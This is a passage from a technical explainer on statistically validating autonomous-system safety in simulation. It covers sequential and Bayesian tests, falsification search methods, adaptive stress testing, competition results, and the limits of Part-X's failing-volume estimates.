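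The engineers can therefore declare the car safe, with 95% confidence, once the stake reaches $20. That takes 3,327 runs if all of them pass, and about 4,470 on average for the braking car. They can check daily, pause, or add runs after a failure. However, the test cannot declare a car unsafe. If $p$ is above roughly 3.9 in 10,000, the stake tends to shrink in the long run and the car may never pass, so somebody has to decide when to stop testing.

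### Bayesian tests

A Bayesian test answers the question that a confidence level leaves open, namely how probable it is that this particular car meets the limit. In exchange, the engineers have to state what they believed about $p$ before the first run. The usual choice is a beta distribution, because it is easy to update. If the prior is $\text{Beta}(a, b)$, then after $m$ failures in $n$ runs the updated belief is

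$$\text{Beta}(a + m,\; b + n - m).$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ work like failures and passes already counted before the test. When the real sample contains thousands of passes and no failures, $b$ matters only if it is large, but even a small change in $a$ has a large effect. The table gives the probability that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000 under four priors.

| Prior | Before any run | After 2,995 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
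|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 0.1% | 95% | 2,994 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common default | 2% | 98.6% | about 1,920 |
| Beta(1, 2000), an optimist | 86% | 99.3% | 995 |
| Beta(2, 1), a pessimist | 0.0001% | 80% | about 4,740 |

The first two are both standard "uninformative" priors, but one requires over 50% more runs than the other. The gap widens for stricter limits. After the same 2,995 clean runs, the probability that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000 is 26% under the first prior and 56% under the second. The data cannot show which prior is right because they contain no failures.

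With the uniform prior, stopping as soon as the probability reaches 95% is almost identical to the repeated Clopper-Pearson check, differing by a single run. So a car exactly at the limit again has about an 11% chance of passing by the time the engineers have allowed three failures. The Bayesian probability is correct whenever one stops if the prior is correct, but a correct prior is a big assumption for a safety case. A prior based on the record of earlier versions would be easier to defend than a default.

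### An early comparison on a fuel controller

*Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2012) applied four tests to a simulated fuel controller for a car engine. Faults occurred at random in three of the controller's sensors, and the fuel rate was required never to be zero for a full second within 100 seconds. The controller met this requirement in about 89% of runs.

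Wald's test was much faster than a fixed-length plan when the target was well below that figure. For a target of 70%, with both error rates at 10%, it needed 34 runs on average, while the fixed plan needed 307. A Bayesian test was faster still, but with a lenient evidence threshold it wrongly accepted a 90% target in four out of five repetitions, when the controller fell just short of 90%. With a stricter threshold, it mostly rejected the target but took nearly 4,000 runs on average. A Bayesian interval estimate was the slowest method, taking up to about 10,900 runs and two hours.

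At a target of 99%, Wald's test accepted the controller every time, after only 6 to 12 runs on average. Kim and colleagues had set the indifference region at three percentage points on either side of the target, so its upper end was above 100%. They explain that even if the upper end is capped at 100%, the first failure makes the test divide by zero. A breakdown of the formula explains the run counts better than chance does, since with the cap in place the test should have needed at least 54 runs without a failure to accept the controller. For strict limits, both ends of the region must be possible probabilities, which is easier to arrange by choosing $p_0$ and $p_1$ separately, as a ratio, than by adding and subtracting a fixed margin.

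The study used only five repetitions per setting and a controller that failed in one run out of nine, so it shows little about how the tests compare when failures are rare. Kim and colleagues expected that targets of 99.99% and above could take several weeks of simulation.

### Testing one version after another

A 5% error rate applies to one test of one version. Suppose a team submits ten successive versions of the braking software, all with $p$ at 1 in 1,000, and tests each on fresh runs with a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one of them passes is

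$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

After twenty versions, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. Since the team stops testing and ships once a version passes, a version that passes falsely goes on the road. Rerunning a failed test on an unchanged version also raises the chance of a false pass, as does restarting an anytime-valid test from zero after a run of poor results.

The remedy is to share a single error budget among all the tests. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this for robot controllers trained in simulation and intended for real use. Its method, Dejavu, runs a betting test on records of the controller currently in use, so a candidate controller doesn't have to control the robot before it passes. In the simplest version of the schedule, test number $j$ gets $\alpha/(j(j+1))$, where $\alpha$ is the total budget. With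 a 5% budget, the first test may err 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many versions follow.

The number of extra runs is moderate. With the zero-failure rule and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the first version would need 3,688 clean runs instead of 2,995, and the tenth would need 7,693. A team that knows it will test at most ten versions can give each an equal share of 0.5%, and each then needs 5,296 clean runs. Dejavu reduces the number of runs further by passing a successful test's share on to the next test, so a team whose candidates usually pass can test the later ones less strictly.

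Tangri and Calliess also require that nobody trains or selects a candidate using its test data. In simulation, a team can easily violate this by accident. If the engineers fix the failures a test found and then rerun the same random seeds, the new version may pass because they tuned it to those runs. They need fresh seeds for every version, and they have to count the abandoned versions as well as the one they ship.

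## How guided search finds failures, and how it compares with random runs

On average, the braking car fails once in 10,000 random runs. Random testing counts every other run simply as a pass, whether the car stopped with metres or centimetres to spare. Guided search measures how close each run came to failing and uses that measurement to choose the next input, so it often finds a failure much sooner.

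### Measuring how close a run came to failing

A run's robustness follows from the requirement by a few fixed rules. A comparison such as "speed < 120" has a robustness of 120 minus the speed at each moment, which is positive as long as the car is below the limit. The other parts of the requirement combine these margins through minima and maxima:

$$\rho(\text{always } \varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\text{eventually } \varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t),$$

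$$\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi) = \min(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)), \qquad \rho(\varphi \text{ or } \psi) = \max(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)),$$

where $t$ runs over the requirement's time window. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum because a single bad moment breaks it, and "eventually" takes the maximum because a single good moment is enough.

Take a car whose speed at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds is 0, 50, 85, 108 and 119.

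| Requirement over the 20 seconds | Margins at the five moments | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Always below 120 | 120, 70, 35, 12, 1 | 1 |
| Eventually above 100 | −100, −50, −15, 8, 19 | 19 |
| Both of these | | 1 |
| At least one of these | | 19 |

If the last speed had been 121, "always below 120" would have had a robustness of −1, and the run would have been a counterexample.

Minima and maxima discard a lot of information, because only one moment of the run determines the result. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, shows this with a cruise controller that must keep a safe distance from the car in front. Ramezani ran a grid of 400 simulations, varying how hard the leading car accelerates at first and how hard it brakes later. When the leading car accelerated hard and then slowed only gently, the gap was smallest at the very start, before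 the inputs had any effect. All these runs had the same robustness, so an optimiser starting there would have no direction to follow. Ramezani also tried measures that take every moment into account. They gave a direction on this plateau, but in other regions one of them led away from the failures, and none guided the search well everywhere.

Requirements that combine several signals cause a different problem. One example is the transmission requirement that limits the car's early speed to 35 if the engine speed stays below 3,000. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness is

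$$\max(\text{peak engine speed} - 3000,\;\; 35 - \text{peak speed in the first 4 seconds}).$$

Suppose a run reaches an engine speed of 4,000 and an early speed of 40. The two numbers are 1,000 and −5, and the robustness is 1,000. A violation needs a high early speed, but raising the early speed doesn't change the robustness. The optimiser can reduce the robustness only by lowering the engine speed, and the easiest way to do that is to drive gently, which makes the car too slow to break the requirement.

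Rescaling the signals to a common range helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that engineers may not know the ranges in advance. ForeSee, a tool in the yearly falsification competition, avoids comparing the signals. It measures the margin of one part of the requirement at a time and checks only whether the other parts are true or false.

### The search loop

Most falsification tools repeat the same steps:

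1. Describe the input signals by a short list of numbers.
2. Run the simulator on them.
3. Compute the robustness of the run.
4. If it is below zero, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, let an optimiser propose new numbers based on the results so far, and go back to step 2.

The braking car shows why this can be so fast. Suppose each standard deviation of perception error reduces the car's clearance by one metre, so that the robustness is $3.72 - x$. Runs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ give robustness values of 3.72 and 2.72. A straight line through these results reaches zero at $x = 3.72$, so the optimiser tries $x = 4$, and the third run fails.

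Real inputs have more dimensions. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) consider the transmission requirement that the speed stay within 120 for the first 20 seconds. They describe the input by seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spaced evenly over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves. With no braking, full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 at 20 seconds, a robustness of +0.42. Full throttle throughout takes it only to 120.2, a robustness of −0.21.

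The shape of the input signals can matter more than the optimiser. Another requirement is that the gearbox must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the competition results of Khandait and colleagues, uniformly random inputs that could jump every five seconds violated this requirement in all ten trials, after about 20 runs on average. In the version where testers chose the shape of the signals, random sampling found a violation in one trial out of ten, after 923 runs.

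### Ways of choosing the next input

*Evolution strategies* work with a batch of inputs at a time. ForeSee uses a popular one called CMA-ES, which samples inputs from a normal distribution, simulates them, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those with the lowest robustness. The method needs no gradients and can handle robustness that varies unevenly across inputs, but each batch requires many simulations.

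*Bayesian optimisation* suits slow simulators, because it puts more computation into choosing each run. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap learned approximation of how robustness depends on the inputs. For any untried input $x$, the surrogate gives a predicted robustness $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One common rule is to simulate next wherever

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

is lowest, where $\kappa$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. With $\kappa = 2$, an input with a predicted robustness of 8 ± 6 scores −4 and one with 5 ± 1 scores 3. The optimiser tries the 8 ± 6 input, because it has a better chance of being a failure even though its prediction is higher. Ramezani reports that the standard method copes badly with more than about 15 input numbers, partly because the surrogate needs too many runs to cover the space. A variant called TuRBO fits the surrogate only in a small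 region around the best input so far.

*Tree search* treats the problem as a series of choices that branch from one another, such as what the wind does in each successive second. At each fork, it picks the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average reward so far, $N$ the number of visits to the fork and $n$ the number of times the search took this branch. The square root is a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its size.

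*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy, often a neural network, that picks the next piece of input during the run. CRLFal, a new competition tool, rewards its network after every step according to how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation. The network therefore gets feedback throughout the run, whereas overall robustness is a single number at the end.

*Language models* can use the meaning of the signals to choose even the first input, when a purely numerical optimiser has no results to guide it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a model the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of the last ten runs, and asked it for the next input. Their tool matched or beat every 2025 entrant on 14 of 21 competition requirements. On six requirements, including the speed limit of 120, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten trials.

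An experiment with a smaller model showed how much the input names helped. When the prompt only numbered the inputs, the model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten trials. When the prompt gave the requirement and called the inputs "throttle" and "brake", it needed an average of 1.4. Such models may also have seen these public benchmarks in training, although it is common knowledge that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster.

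The approach did badly where the names gave no such hint. On a controller that positions a levitating magnet, the main version of the tool found a violation in one of ten trials, on the 97th of its 100 permitted simulations. Uniformly random sampling found one in all ten trials, after an average of 39 simulations. Each proposal on the transmission benchmark also took 82 seconds, so the method saves time only if the simulator is slow. These tests used GPT-5-generation models, and current ones would probably do better.

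Engineers can also test extreme values instead of using an optimiser. If each of $n$ inputs takes only its lowest or highest allowed value, there are $2^n$ combinations, which Ramezani calls corners. Alternating between corners and random points was a strong baseline in the thesis, and it beat the optimisers on some benchmark problems.

For example, with the speed limit of 120 and the ten-number input above, only the four throttle settings and two brake settings in the first 25 seconds affect the outcome. If each of these six had to be within 5% of its extreme, a uniformly random input would break the limit about once in 64 million runs. But at least 16 of the 1,024 corners, or one in 64, break it, because the other four numbers can take either extreme.

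### Random sampling in the 2026 competition

For the 2026 competition, each team ran its tool ten times on each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The teams used their own computers and submitted the inputs that they said caused violations. The organisers then checked these inputs with a separate program wherever it supported the benchmark. The program rejected some inputs from one tool because the throttle was exactly 61.2 degrees, just outside the allowed range. The true value had been slightly lower, but the file format had rounded it up.

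The table compares uniform random sampling with three of the guided tools, for inputs of a fixed form. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those successful trials. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, which mostly moves to better inputs but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

| Requirement | Uniform random | ForeSee | CRLFal | ATheNA |
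|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 0 |
| AT2: engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) | 10 (83) |
| CC2: the gap between the last two of five cars keeps returning to 15 or more | 10 (12) | 0 | 10 (4) | 10 (84) |
| CC4: that gap keeps returning to 8 or more for 5 seconds at a time | 0 | 8 (523) | 8 (44) | 1 (557) |

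On AT2 and CC2, random sampling did as well as most of the guided tools and better than some. It also found violations of nine of the ten transmission requirements in every trial. For one of these, about how long the gearbox stays in third gear, it needed only 1.5 runs on average to find a violation, so most random inputs must violate that requirement. Guidance helps little when failures fill a large part of the input space, and it can make the search worse when robustness values direct the optimiser away from failures.

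Random sampling never found a violation of AT1 or CC4, while ForeSee and CRLFal did so in at least eight trials out of ten. GLLMPro, a tool that uses a language model, violated AT1 with its first simulation in all ten trials. Ten trials of 1,500 random runs without a violation still put AT1's failing volume below 2 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Random sampling can easily miss a region that small, but an optimiser can find it if robustness falls steadily towards it.

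Khandait and colleagues don't name a winner, and the table isn't a fair ranking. CRLFal's team limited it to 100 simulations per trial. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered each model and wrote search hints by hand, though this didn't help on AT1. Ψ-TaLiRo had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model.

The competition's results also depend on which tools enter. In 2026, no tool found a violation of the pressure requirement for a steam condenser. In 2025, the tool FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, found a violation in all ten trials, using about 45 simulations on average.

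### Searching for likely failures

Most of these tools stop at any counterexample, however far-fetched. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, argue that this isn't enough, because in many domains a failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into one's lane at the last moment, and no software can prevent the collision. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure. An agent picks the disturbances at each time step and receives the reward

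$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \ln p(x_t) & \text{at every step before the end,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how far the run stayed from failure and $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance at step $t$. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying densities, so the step rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the agent does best by causing a failure through the most ordinary disturbances that will do it. For example, three steps with densities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.01 score −6.4 in total, and three steps at 0.1 score −6.9. The agent would prefer one big surprise to three moderate ones.

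Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system then in development. They had it only as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read or set, so the agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight, which let the tree search return to any earlier point and branch off.

The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued its instruction but before the pilot reacted, so the instruction sent them back towards each other. Searches with three aircraft found collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same climb instruction and never separated vertically, a rare flaw that the developers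 already knew about.

The 18% is the share of starting situations from which the search found a collision. It doesn't measure how likely a collision is in any one of them, and that probability may be tiny. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether a collision was impossible or the search missed one.

They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace, by searching for flights in which one system failed and the other didn't. Across 2,700 encounters, they found 28 collision paths where only ACAS X failed and 39 where only TCAS failed, and they take some reassurance from the difference. This difference is fairly weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, because the search kept up to ten paths per encounter and the 28 came from only ten encounters. The random-sampling studies they cite are better evidence for that claim.

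*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found failures that were more likely to occur, with less effort. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an agent rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never cause a failure. The distance term $d$ normally prevents this, but some systems have no obvious measure of distance to failure. Koren and Kochenderfer used go-explore, an algorithm that stores the states it has reached and explores onwards from them. Without a distance term, it found collisions between a car and a crossing pedestrian in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

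A search for the single most likely failure can miss other kinds of failure that are nearly as likely. Diffusion-based failure sampling tries to produce the whole range of failures, each in proportion to its likelihood in operation. It simulates random disturbances, keeps those that came closest to failure, and trains a diffusion model (the type of network behind many image generators) to produce more like them. It then repeats the process with the new samples. According to *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), the method's samples matched the true failures better than those of rival methods on five test problems with up to 1,200 numerical inputs.

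*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the best samples so far. In one driving scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two common kinds and too many of a rare one. Up to 21% of the diffusion model's samples led to collisions.

### A commercial truck planner

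Researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple driving software, which fails often. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance. Along the road, for example, the standard deviation is 1 plus 2% of the distance to the car. Under random noise, a standard academic driver model crashed in 40% of runs, while the commercial planner never crashed.

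| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | about 3% (nine collisions) | −1,491 |

The searches took more than those 300 runs, because each method had trained on 1,000 runs beforehand. Warner and colleagues had also tried 15 settings for adaptive stress testing, at 300 runs each. But the searches clearly found collisions faster than random sampling. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 88% of its training runs, and the diffusion method in 2.4%.

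Noise with a log-probability closer to zero is more likely. The gap of 1,379 between the two methods corresponds to a factor of about $10^{599}$ for runs of equal length, so the failures from adaptive stress testing were far less plausible under the noise model. Those from diffusion-based sampling were about as likely as ordinary random noise sequences. Adaptive stress testing also tended to find similar failures. According to Warner and colleagues, a cut-in collision requires noise biased to the left, but the agent also unnecessarily biased the noise to the right beforehand.

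The noise model draws an independent error at every time step, so it treats any lasting bias as very unlikely. A miscalibrated sensor could easily produce such a bias, so the log-probabilities correctly rank the failures by likelihood only for sensors whose errors are independent across time steps.

The random runs may look like a wasted effort, but they are the only ones in the table that directly bound the failure probability. By the zero-failure rule, 2,000 clean runs give

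$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.15\%$$

with 95% confidence. The claim covers this planner in this cut-in scenario under the assumed noise.

The collisions that the searches found are consistent with that bound. If $p$ were 1 in 10,000, collisions would exist for a search to find, but there would still be an 82% chance that 2,000 random runs contained none.

The agent had learned to choose noise that causes collisions, so 94.6% isn't a failure probability. Similarly, if a search draws the braking car's perception errors from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead of 0, about 90% of its runs fail, but $p$ is still 1 in 10,000. The diffusion method's 3% isn't an estimate of $p$ either, and it is 20 times the upper bound from the random runs. To estimate $p$ from steered runs, engineers would have to weight each run by its probability under the operating distribution divided by its probability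 under the search.

The searches were useful for diagnosis instead. Of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, Warner and colleagues class four as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough. They attribute the other five to the planner, whose developers can fix them.

### What a counterexample proves

One counterexample proves that a strict "never" requirement is false in the model. For example, if the simulated truck must never hit the car, one collision under allowed noise refutes the requirement.

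A counterexample proves a failure without a confidence level, and it doesn't matter how the engineers found the input, because anyone with the same simulator and software version can replay it and check the result. The search can therefore use hand-written hints, a language model's guess or 15 rounds of tuning. A statistical test, by contrast, loses its guarantee if the engineers stop when the results look good, reuse old seeds or leave out abandoned versions.

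But a counterexample can't refute a probability limit, such as the truck's 0.15%. One failing input doesn't even show that $p$ is above zero, since any exact value of a continuous input has probability zero. In practice, nearby inputs usually fail too. The braking car fails at $x = 5$ and at every other value above 3.72.

A strict "never" may also be the wrong requirement. If an oncoming driver can always swerve at the last moment, "the car never collides" is false for every car, so a counterexample gives no reason to prefer one design to another. Engineers then need to rule out such inputs in advance, require only that the software avoid every collision that braking could have prevented, or limit the probability of a collision.

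Counterexamples remain useful after a repair because each takes only one run to replay. If version 2.3 of the braking software fails at $x = 5$ and version 2.4 passes, the engineers know that they have fixed the failure at that input. The new version may still fail at $x = 4$, an input about 90 times as likely to occur as $x = 5$.

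## What can be claimed when a search finds no failure

Suppose a falsification tool simulates a car 1,500 times and every run meets the requirement. If the inputs were random, the zero-failure rule would put the failure probability below 0.2% with 95% confidence. Guided runs don't support such a bound, no matter how many there are. Researchers have tried to get a guarantee from a surrogate model instead, with mixed results.

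### Why guided runs can't go into the zero-failure rule

The rule assumes that every run is drawn independently from one stated distribution. An optimiser breaks both conditions because it uses earlier results to choose each input and favours inputs likely to give low robustness.

Suppose the engineers vary two inputs, fog density and road wetness, each from 0 to 1. The car fails whenever both are above 0.5, which is a quarter of the input space. When both are close to 0, the road is clear and dry and the car drives faster, so its clearance shrinks there too, though never below half a metre. An optimiser that starts near this corner of the input space follows the falling robustness into it and spends all 1,500 runs there. The zero-failure rule would then give a failing volume of at most 0.2%, when it is 25%. Uniformly random inputs would have produced a failure after four runs on average.

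In the 2026 competition, ForeSee never broke the car-following requirement CC2. If it used its whole budget in all ten trials, it completed 15,000 runs without a failure, and the zero-failure rule would imply that at most 0.02% of the inputs fail. Yet random sampling broke CC2 after about 12 runs on average, which means that about 8% of the inputs fail.

Restarting the search from random points gives independent results, which can be used to bound the probability that a search of this kind finds a failure. If ten independent searches find none, that probability is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. This doesn't bound the volume of failing inputs, because every search may converge to the same safe region.

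### Why eventual convergence gives no bound

Some optimisers come with a proof that they will eventually find the lowest robustness. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) notes that such methods often need many runs to get close. The engineers can't tell from the proof alone whether 1,500 runs are enough.

If an optimiser chooses one run in ten uniformly at random and steers the rest, its random runs will eventually hit any failing region that fills a fraction $V > 0$ of the search space. If the steered runs never hit the region, the average wait is about $10/V$ runs, and the engineers don't know $V$. When $V$ is 1 in a million, that wait is ten million runs. After 1,500 runs, the random ones have had only a 0.015% chance of finding the failure.

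The 150 random runs, a tenth of the total, support a bound by themselves. If they are independent and none fails, the failing volume is at most 2% of the search space with 95% confidence. The 1,350 guided runs can't tighten that bound.

### How Part-X estimates the failing volume

Pedrielli and colleagues designed the Part-X algorithm to give a numerical answer after a limited number of runs. It uses Gaussian processes, which are surrogate models that give a bell curve of possible robustness values for each untried input. The curve is narrow near inputs that the algorithm has already simulated and wider far from them. Part-X works as follows:

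1. Treat the whole input space as one box, and simulate a few inputs spread across it.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to their robustness values, and use it to choose more inputs where robustness may be low.
3. Evaluate the Gaussian process at many random points in the box, which takes no simulation, and compute the lowest and highest plausible robustness:

$$L = \min_x\,[\mu(x) - z\,\sigma(x)], \qquad U = \max_x\,[\mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)],$$

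where $\mu$ is the predicted robustness, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $z$ about 2.

4. If $L$ is above zero, class the box as satisfying the requirement. If $U$ is below zero, class it as violating. Otherwise cut the box in two along a randomly chosen input and repeat the process on each half.
5. Spend some runs on boxes that already have a class, and reopen any box whose updated prediction no longer supports it.
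6. Stop when the budget runs out or no undecided box is large enough to cut. Then estimate the failing volume as the share of the input space where a chosen quantile of the predicted robustness is negative.

The braking car shows why this can work well. Its robustness is $3.72 - x$, and the engineers test perception errors from −6 to 6. The first box contains both passes and failures, so Part-X cuts it at 0. The left half is clearly safe. Part-X cuts the right half at 3 and then at 4.5. It then classifies everything below 3 as satisfying and everything above 4.5 as violating, and leaves the part between undecided. If the Gaussian processes are right, the failing volume is between 12.5% and 25% of the test range. One more cut, at 3.75, can narrow this to between 18.75% and 25%, which contains the true value of 19%.

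On three standard two-input test functions, Part-X estimated failing volumes of 40.7%, 7.6% and 17.7%, close to the 40.7%, 7.6% and 17.0% from random sampling. Counting every undecided box as failing would have been safer but much less accurate, giving 29% instead of 7.6% on the second function.

### What the error bounds assume

The proofs assume that robustness is bounded and is smooth within each of a set of regions. They also assume that the parameters of the Gaussian process are known in advance and that the process passes a cross-validation check on its first few points. The most doubtful assumption is probably the one about the parameters, which include how quickly robustness can change from one input to the next. Part-X has to estimate this from its own runs. If 20 runs all give similar positive values, the fitted process will predict similar values between them with little uncertainty,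 even if there is a narrow failing region that every run missed.

The theorems also give very loose bounds for realistic budgets. For a box with $n$ runs, the proof starts from the statement that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error rate of the classification is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n},$$

where $P$ is a probability taken from the Gaussian process. Even in the best case, with $P = 1$, 40 runs at $\alpha = 5\%$ limit the error rate only to 28%. Getting it down to 1% takes about 2,000 runs in a single box, and 2,000 runs was Part-X's entire budget for each search in the competition. Bounds of this form also normally require independent samples, whereas Part-X chooses many of its runs by optimisation. So the very small failing volumes that Part-X reports must come from the Gaussian processes and not from these theorems.

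Pedrielli and colleagues interpret the failing volume as the probability that a failing input exists, but these are different quantities. The braking car's failing volume is 19%, while the probability that a failing input exists is 100%. In the 2023 journal version of *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues suggest that engineers add test cases until they are confident enough that no undiscovered failure remains. A small estimated volume can't establish that, because a failing region of any positive size contains failing inputs.

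### Where Part-X worked: the F-16

The 2021 paper also tested Part-X on the F-16 benchmark with its three starting angles, running 50 searches at each of several starting altitudes, with at most 5,000 runs per search. At 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated the failing volume at 0.069%, and uniform sampling estimated it at 0.068%. At 2,338 feet, where failures are much rarer, Part-X found a failure in 35 of its 50 searches. Uniform sampling did so in only 15 of 50 repetitions, even though its reported failure rate implies well over 100,000 runs in each.

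Neither method found a failure at a starting altitude of 2,338.5 feet, but Part-X estimated a failing volume of 3 in a million, with an upper limit of 9 in a million. This estimate was probably too high. Between neighbouring altitudes, the lowest clearance that Part-X found rose by almost exactly as much as the starting altitude, which suggests that it had found the worst input each time. At 2,338.5 feet the lowest clearance was 0.06 feet, so the simulated aircraft probably never hits the ground from there.

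At 2,350 feet the upper limit fell to 4.8 in 100 million. Under the zero-failure rule, reaching that limit would take about 62 million uniform runs without a failure, roughly 12,000 times as many runs as Part-X used. This saving depends on the aircraft's clearance changing smoothly between the tested angles. That is a reasonable assumption for three angles and a flight model whose clearance never fell below 11 feet, but a much bigger one for systems with many inputs or sudden switches.

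### Where Part-X failed: the 2026 competition

Khandait and colleagues list Part-X's 95% bounds on the failing volume for most of the competition's requirements. The organisers reused these results from 2025 because the benchmarks had not changed. They decline to analyse the bounds in depth, but readers can check the bounds against their results for uniform random sampling.

One transmission requirement, AT52, is that the gearbox must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, and the organisers' separate program confirmed every one. Yet Part-X's lower and upper 95% bounds on the failing volume are both 0. Uniform sampling also found a violation in all ten trials, after 74.1 runs on average. Each trial stopped at its first failure, so there were ten failures in 741 runs, which gives an estimated failing volume of about 1.3%. If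 the true volume were 0, uniform sampling would practically never have found a failure.

The table compares the two methods on five requirements. Both sets of results are for the version of the competition that fixed the format and range of the input signals. The intervals for random sampling were calculated from the published run counts. For CCx, which sets a minimum gap between all five cars, the interval uses only the number of successful trials.

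| Requirement | Random trials with a failure | Average runs to first failure | Failing volume from random runs (95% interval) | Part-X's 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT52 | 10 of 10 | 74.1 | 0.65% to 2.3% | 0 to 0 |
| CCx | 6 of 10 | 396.7 | 0.02% to 0.14% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54 | 10 of 10 | 47.9 | 1.0% to 3.5% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6b | 10 of 10 | 472.2 | 0.10% to 0.36% | 3.4% to 20% |
| CC1 | 10 of 10 | 16.4 | 3.0% to 10% | 28% to 89% |

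The last two rows show errors in the opposite direction. By the same calculation, across all 16 transmission and car-following requirements, Part-X's interval is entirely above the random-sampling interval on ten, entirely below it on two, and overlaps it on four. An overestimate is the safer error, but it shows that the stated 95% isn't reliable.

Part-X's own run counts also suggest that fewer than 28% of inputs fail on CC1. At least five of its ten trials had no failure in the first 20 runs, which the algorithm spreads across the input space. If 28% of inputs failed, only about one trial in 800 would start this way.

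Khandait and colleagues don't explain these figures, so the causes suggested here are inferences. The most likely cause is the number of inputs. The transmission takes 14 numbers as input and the car-following model takes 40. Part-X makes at least 20 new runs in every undecided box, so 2,000 runs cover at most 100 boxes, too few to halve the space once along each of 14 inputs. Gears probably add to the problem for AT52, because they are whole numbers and the robustness may jump between a few values instead of changing smoothly. A Gaussian process fitted to identical values has an estimated variance of zero, so it predicts the same value everywhere with no uncertainty. Even after Part-X finds a failure, the model may predict negative robustness only in a tiny neighbourhood that contains none of Part-X's random evaluation points.

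The exact zeros would then follow from how Part-X computes its bounds. In the 2021 experiments, the bounds match the average estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations across repeated searches. If the competition team used the same method and all ten searches estimated zero, the result would be 0 ± 0, the same as the Wald interval for a sample with no failures. Repeating the search measures how consistent the estimates are, but ten searches with the same unsuitable model can all give the same wrong estimate.

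A simpler explanation for the overestimates may be that Part-X can count an input as failing when a pessimistic quantile of its predicted robustness is negative. Large regions where the predictions are uncertain can therefore add to the estimate.

The F-16 result is the most worrying for anyone relying on a search that found nothing. Part-X found no failure in ten trials and again gave bounds of 0 and 0, and someone with only that result would have had no reason to doubt it. But the four other approaches with F-16 results found a failure in every trial, after between 46 and 389 simulations on average. A difference in set-up could explain the disagreement, since the organisers' checking program doesn't support the F-16 model.

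### Conformal prediction

In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) keep the surrogate model but measure its errors on fresh random runs. They draw independent inputs from a stated distribution, simulate the system on each one and split the results into two halves. The first half trains a surrogate $\hat\mu$, which can be a polynomial, a neural network or a Gaussian process. They use the second half, the calibration runs, to measure how far the surrogate's predictions are from the true robustness.

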